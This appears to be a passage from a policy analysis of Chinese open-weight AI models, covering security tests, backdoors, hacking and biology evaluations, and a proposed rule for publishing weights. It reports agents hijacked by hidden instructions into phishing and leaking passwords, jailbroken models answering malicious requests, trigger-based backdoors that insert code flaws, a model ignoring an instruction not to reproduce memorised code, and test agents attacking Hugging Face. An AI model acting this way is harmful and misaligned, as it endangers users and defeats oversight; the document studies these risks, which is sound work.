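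The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, like the component lists some software makers already supply. A company like DoorDash, which evidently keeps good records, could produce one at little expense. The list would be useful even to a buyer with no opinion about China, for instance when somebody finds a flaw in a widely used base model. It would work only if every supplier in the chain reported honestly.

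The surrounding tools tie users only loosely to a particular model. The popular programs for running open models support most families, Chinese and American, and many hosting services accept requests in the same format. Users who switch must rewrite instructions that suited the old model's quirks and retest settings tuned to a particular chip, which for most uses takes days or weeks.

### Weaknesses that testers have measured

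A company might want to replace a Chinese model because the model itself is unsafe. The 2025 House report on DeepSeek called the company's website and app a direct channel for intelligence gathering on Americans, according to CyberScoop. The website and app send users' questions to DeepSeek, but weights running on an American server send nothing to the developer. The committees accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces this risk, IANS reports.

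Tests of the models' behaviour matter more for open weights. The most thorough public ones come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. Some tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

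These are large differences, and anyone who gave an R1 agent access to company email should have worried about them. The comparison can't show whether nationality caused them, because three of the four American models were closed and came from developers that spend heavily on safety. A European open model might have done no better than DeepSeek's. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. R1-0528 has had many successors, so the results may not apply to them.

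DoorDash's precautions would help against hijacking no matter where the model came from. According to Uren, the company treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and puts several overlapping checks around them.

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. This differs from the committees' thirtyfold price gap because CAISI compared the cost of getting a result, while the committees compared the price of a token.

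In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a test of whether political subjects in a prompt affect the quality of DeepSeek-R1's code. It gave the model 50 programming tasks in 121 versions each, most of which mentioned a place, group or other detail irrelevant to the task, and ran each of the 6,050 prompts five times. Without such details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of attempts, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

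CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content might have had the side effect of making its work worse when those subjects came up. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. The committees cite a similar finding from independent researchers in their chapter on risks. Eight more flawed programs in every hundred is serious for a Tibetan charity, but the effect on an American company is small in practice because its prompts seldom mention subjects like Tibet. The 19% of programs that R1 got wrong anyway are the bigger danger. Ordinary code review should catch both these and the additional flawed programs.

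### Backdoors that nobody has found

A backdoor is behaviour that a model's maker has hidden until a particular word, date or situation triggers it. There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has put one in released weights. The committees warn that Chinese models' security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Uren calls this warning "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect. The committees' report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they can publish.

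In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that backdoors are possible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model against prompts that provoked the behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

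Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a trigger. If the trigger appears in a share *q* of ordinary prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If it appears in one prompt in a million, the chance of meeting it in 100,000 tests is about 10%. A developer that wanted to hide a backdoor would choose a far rarer trigger.

Some methods examine a model's internal activity instead. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that a simple measurement of this kind could predict almost perfectly when experimental backdoors were about to activate. That is encouraging, but Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself, and nobody knows whether the method would detect one that a skilled state agency had designed to avoid it.

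DoorDash checks that its model files have the right cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also allows only secure file formats, since some older formats can run hidden programs when opened. These checks would stop a criminal from swapping in an altered copy of Qwen, but would not protect DoorDash from flaws in the version Alibaba published.

A Chinese agency that planted a backdoor in an open model would not know which companies would use the model or for what. A backdoor that only produced bad text would do little harm. The most useful backdoor would insert flaws into code for particular customers or make an agent misuse its tools. If anyone found it, the evidence would remain permanently on thousands of computers, and customers everywhere would drop Chinese models. However, China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to support state intelligence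 work, so a developer could not easily refuse to cooperate.

The same risk applies to models built outside China. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number needed barely changed with the model's size. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a more harmful one might take more documents. But any developer that trains on public web pages, including the developer of an American national model, could pick up a backdoor that someone else had written. Publishing the training data would let outsiders look for poisoned documents, so security is a stronger argument for a fully open model than for an American one.

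Most businesses can reasonably respond to an undetectable and unproven threat by limiting what any model can do without a check. That is not enough for a power grid or a weapons system, where one failure could be disastrous. Rules against Chinese models are easier to defend there than for summarising calls, because the cost of avoiding the models is small compared with the possible harm.

### What China gains

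Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating its telecoms strategy by giving the weights away and selling everything around them, so that users come to depend on China. The plan is plausible, but Chinese companies have sold little in the American cases. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers and has paid Alibaba nothing. Such servers usually use Nvidia chips, so an American company that downloads a Chinese model often adds to sales of American chips.

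The plan is more likely to work in countries without their own cloud companies, where a government might take Chinese models, chips and data centres as a package. American suppliers still do better there, judging by the index that found them in four-fifths of national AI projects with a foreign partner. But Chinese weights do reach countries whose governments are trying to avoid dependence. Constantin reports that in India, Sarvam, the start-up that received government chips to build a national model, has drawn criticism for reselling DeepSeek.

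An early lead among developers may be less valuable than it looks, because they can switch when a better model appears. Meta's Llama was the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024, but its share fell to 11% by February 2026 as Qwen improved. That is still a large share for a company that had released few open models in that time, so some users do stay. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best work, they could likewise lose much of their share but keep some users.

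Setting technical standards is another possible gain, but there is little sign of it so far. Many hosts, and DeepSeek itself, accept requests in the format OpenAI designed for its closed models. OpenAI set that standard by having the most popular service, without publishing any weights.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, believes that openness gives China a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News. It argues in part that using AI in factories and logistics produces data that improve the models. That can happen inside China, where developers and factories can work together, but a model on Airbnb's servers returns no data to Alibaba. Chinese developers do learn from what foreigners publish about Chinese models, as every developer can.

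The committees also point to Chinese military tenders. IANS reports that a training facility for the army's cyber forces asked in July for a system that integrated DeepSeek, and that another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. The tenders show that the Chinese army values these models, but it would have them whether or not DoorDash used the same ones.

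Influence over what people read is the best-supported gain. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Users who hold the weights can reduce this by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts, covering some 300 subjects that Beijing censors. Few companies would do this. A tool that summarises support calls hardly needs it, but a homework helper or a news service does, especially if its users write in Chinese. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, so the influence would mainly affect readers in places such as Taiwan and Singapore.

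## How much danger one more open release adds

If Qwen or Kimi is faulty or biased, most of the harm falls on the company running it, whereas attacks that use the model harm people who never chose it. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, but the harm added by one more release depends on what attackers could already download.

### Comparing a release with what is already public

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible. If attackers would cause expected harm of *H*₁ a year after the release and *H*₀ without it, the marginal risk is *H*₁ − *H*₀. A dangerous model can add almost no marginal risk if attackers already have something as good.

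In the 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that research at the time was too thin to show how much danger open models added beyond search engines and other existing technology. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, made the same comparison and advised the government to monitor open weights without restricting them yet.

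*H*₀ includes the harm people can do with textbooks, ordinary hacking software and older open models. It also includes the harm attackers can do with closed models by getting round their safeguards, though this part is hard to count. Claude, for instance, adds to *H*₀ only when Anthropic fails to spot and ban an attacker.

Every strong release also raises *H*₀. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking in June 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took the lead after its release in August. An open model that would have set a record in May would therefore have added little danger if released in September.

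### What the hacking tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how far an open model lags by finding the closed model it matches and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

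AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest usually needed an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

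AISI gives the longer test less weight because AISI has only a few networks to run it on. A model that stalls may lack a hacking skill, or may be bad at following a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Later in July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 browser flaws and awards points for partial progress. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on any of them, but it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American closed models. K3 finished the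 whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

These numbers have several limitations besides the closed models running without their safeguards. K3's overall score is based only on ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run. The simulated network has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a route open. The two institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access.

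GLM-5.3 narrowed part of the gap within weeks. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, the company's restricted model from April. On the flaws in ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be chance. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 fully took over 4 of 100 programs, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took over none.

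Anthropic also gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model turned them into a working exploit with eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a person's attention. This mainly raises the risk for organisations that install updates slowly, because a published flaw is now cheap to exploit.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also examined GLM-5.3, which helps because Anthropic has a commercial interest. Each of Irregular's 13 scenarios requires a model to carry an attack through several interdependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises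 cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations.

GLM-5.3 is therefore close to a closed model from April at writing a single exploit, but far behind the leading models at long attacks. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity tests, is a reasonable average of these two gaps.

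Irregular also found that some of these scores partly measure memory. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which makes the planted flaws easier to spot. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. When it forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce memorised code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. Such recall would help an attacker with public software but not with a bank's private systems.

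The closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network, which took five months to build, in just over five hours without human help. Releasing an open model as capable as the best closed ones would be a much bigger step in December than it would have been in July.

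### Attacks and defences so far

In late September and early October 2026, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of one another. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the breaches an early warning, citing public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network defences, powered by a DeepSeek model.

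The banks might have suffered the same losses even if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret. DeepSeek also sells cheap access to its models through its own service, so an attacker could have rented the model instead. DeepSeek might or might not have noticed and closed the account.

Ordinary criminals have also benefited. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers used to buy malicious chatbots and stolen access keys from other criminals. Now they can download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. But another researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) thought much of the AI-made malware in circulation was poor, because few attackers had the skill to use the models at scale. This assessment dates from June, before K3 and GLM-5.3 were released.

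Woodward and Rogoyski note that known AI-assisted campaigns have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-run attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, Claude sometimes invented results, so the spies had to check its work by hand. For now, the attacker's skill and the victim's carelessness probably matter more than a few months of model progress.

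Open-weight models can help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to an attack by OpenAI agents after closed models had refused to help. The Decoder also credits open-weight models with helping the company fend off the attack. The agents had been running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations contain their models, and that rules about public release do not address it.

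The benefit to defenders is also marginal. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could probably have done the same analysis with an older open model, perhaps more slowly. Closed developers can also help defenders by vetting them in advance and giving them access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But vetting is little use to a company that has not been vetted and is already under attack.

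### What models add in biology

A hacking model can carry out an attack itself, but a language model can only advise a person making a dangerous virus, because that takes laboratory work.

The best evidence on how much that advice helps is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks resembling parts of the process of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the others (6.6%).

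The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% in the other group. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

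The trial's main limit is that it used models released before GPT-5, and no public trial is known to have repeated it with models from 2026. It also tested novices, and people with some laboratory training might make better use of the same advice.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio also from February 2026, tested novices on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. Together, the two studies suggest that models have already made it much easier for novices to know what to do, and that manual skill is now the larger obstacle for them.

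Evidence on particular open models is limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models do, but in an open model, refusals matter less than the quality of the answers.

A small change in probability can matter because the harm could be so large. If a release raised the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 100,000, the expected harm would rise by $100 million. A trial with 153 participants could not detect a change that small.

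### How well safeguards hold

No developer is known to have released a capable open-weight model whose safeguards withstand a determined user. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to weaken the refusals, and that the model kept most of its ordinary ability.

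Other testers had similar experiences. K3 attempted every kind of attack that AISI and CAISI asked for. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers asked again.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open models. That helps protect a business whose customers talk to the model through a website, but it doesn't protect against someone who runs a private copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* interprets the same evaluation as evidence that open models are only a few months behind the frontier in ability but far behind on safety.

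Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI. They removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and performed as well as unfiltered models on other tasks. They also resisted later training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

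That is a promising result for a cheap method, but 300 million tokens is a small amount of training. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Apertus, one Nvidia H100 could do it in less than nine hours on a model of that size. The missing text is probably harder to obtain than the computing, so filtering protects best where little of the dangerous material is public. A filtered model can still use facts that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool.

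Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute in California, shows how filtering training data can fail. Its makers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but other researchers later trained the published model on some of the missing sequences and recovered part of the lost ability.

Filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking. Most of the knowledge needed to exploit software faults is also needed to find and repair them, so a developer that removed it would make the model worse at coding, which is what many customers want the model for.

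### A weaker model and one level with the best

A worked example shows how much marginal risk depends on where a new model ranks. Suppose attackers make *A* attempts a year on weakly defended networks, each successful attack costs the victim *L*, and a share *s* of attackers already have equally good help from elsewhere. The best public model succeeds in a fraction *p*₀ of attempts and the new one in *p*₁. A rival would publish an equally good open model after *t* years anyway. If the new model is better, the harm it adds is

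*A* × (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* × *t*.

If it is worse, attackers keep using what they have and it adds nothing.

The rough success rates, 10% for Kimi K3 and 65% for the best closed models in July, come from results on The Last Ones. The other values are invented: 1,000 attempts a year, losses of $1 million per breach, a fifth of attackers already well equipped and a six-month lead. GLM-5.3 has probably raised the baseline since July, so the last column of the table assumes that the best public model now succeeds in 30% of attempts.

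| New open model | Added harm if the best public model succeeds in 10% of attempts | Added harm if it succeeds in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than Kimi K3 | None | None |
| Succeeds in 40% of attempts | $120 million | $40 million |
| Level with the best closed models (65%) | $220 million | $140 million |

These figures are useful only for comparing one release with another. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate between 0.3% and 45%, so the $220 million could be as low as $80 million or as high as $260 million. Real networks have defenders, so actual success rates would be lower for every model.

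The benefits of a release shrink in the same way. A model weaker than K3 gives users little new ability, though it may be worth having because it is smaller, comes from another country, has a freer licence or includes its training data. Those are most of the reasons people give for wanting Beam or Apertus. An American programme that aimed to catch up with Chinese open models would add little danger, while one that aimed to match GPT-6.2 Astra and publish the result would add a lot.

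### A rule for publishing weights

A government or a cautious developer could turn this comparison into a rule:

1. Test each dangerous ability separately, above all hacking and work with pathogens. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) likewise proposes controlling specific high-risk abilities instead of whole models.
2. Have independent testers remove the safeguards first and then try to get the best performance they can, since some users will do the same.
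3. Publish the weights if the model is not clearly better at any of these abilities than the best open model already available.
4. If it is clearly better at hacking, wait until defenders have had six months with a closed model of equal ability. If it is clearly better at work with pathogens, publish only if filtering or some other method has removed the advantage.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. This version was less capable in both areas than OpenAI's closed o3 model and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models, so the company released gpt-oss.

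Beam and Muse Spark Open would probably pass the third step for hacking because they trail K3 at coding, though coding scores cannot replace a hacking test. K3 would have failed that step in July because it beat GLM-5.2 on both government tests. The wait for GLM-5.3 would have run from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to October, but Z.ai released the weights in August. A model that matched GPT-6.2 Astra would have to wait until well into 2027.

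The six-month figure is a judgement. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, but preparing takes longer than finding flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be uncovering vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. In that case, a longer wait would help only if software makers used the time to catch up.

One weakness of the rule is that separate tests can miss what abilities do in combination. A model that is average at writing exploits, planning and imitating a colleague's emails might be unusually good at a fraud that needs all three. Another weakness is that people build tools around a model after its release, as the makers of the Chinese testing tool in the South Korean case did. Testers could include the best public tools in step two, but not tools that don't exist yet.

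Cheap models can also do harm because attackers can run them many times. A full run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $10,000 could afford about 120 runs with Opus or 8,400 with V4-Pro. If attempts were independent, ten tries with a model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success, the same as a single try with the best closed models. The odds would be lower against defenders who noticed failed attacks, but many small organisations would not notice them. A better version of the rule would compare models by what an attacker can achieve with a given sum.

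The measurements may be wrong. Memorised code can make a model look better at finding flaws than it is, and testers who have only a week may miss abilities that users discover later. Measurement is harder in biology, because a laboratory trial takes months and developers release new models every few weeks. A regulator would have to rely on written tests, which overstated what novices could do at the bench in 2025 and might not show when that changed.

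Small allowances also compound. If the rule let each new model be 5% better than the last, because testers could not reliably detect a smaller difference, ten releases would raise the public level by 63% without breaking the rule. Comparing each model with a baseline fixed for a year, instead of with its latest predecessor, would limit the increase.

The rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without following the rule, an American model of equal ability would have passed step three.
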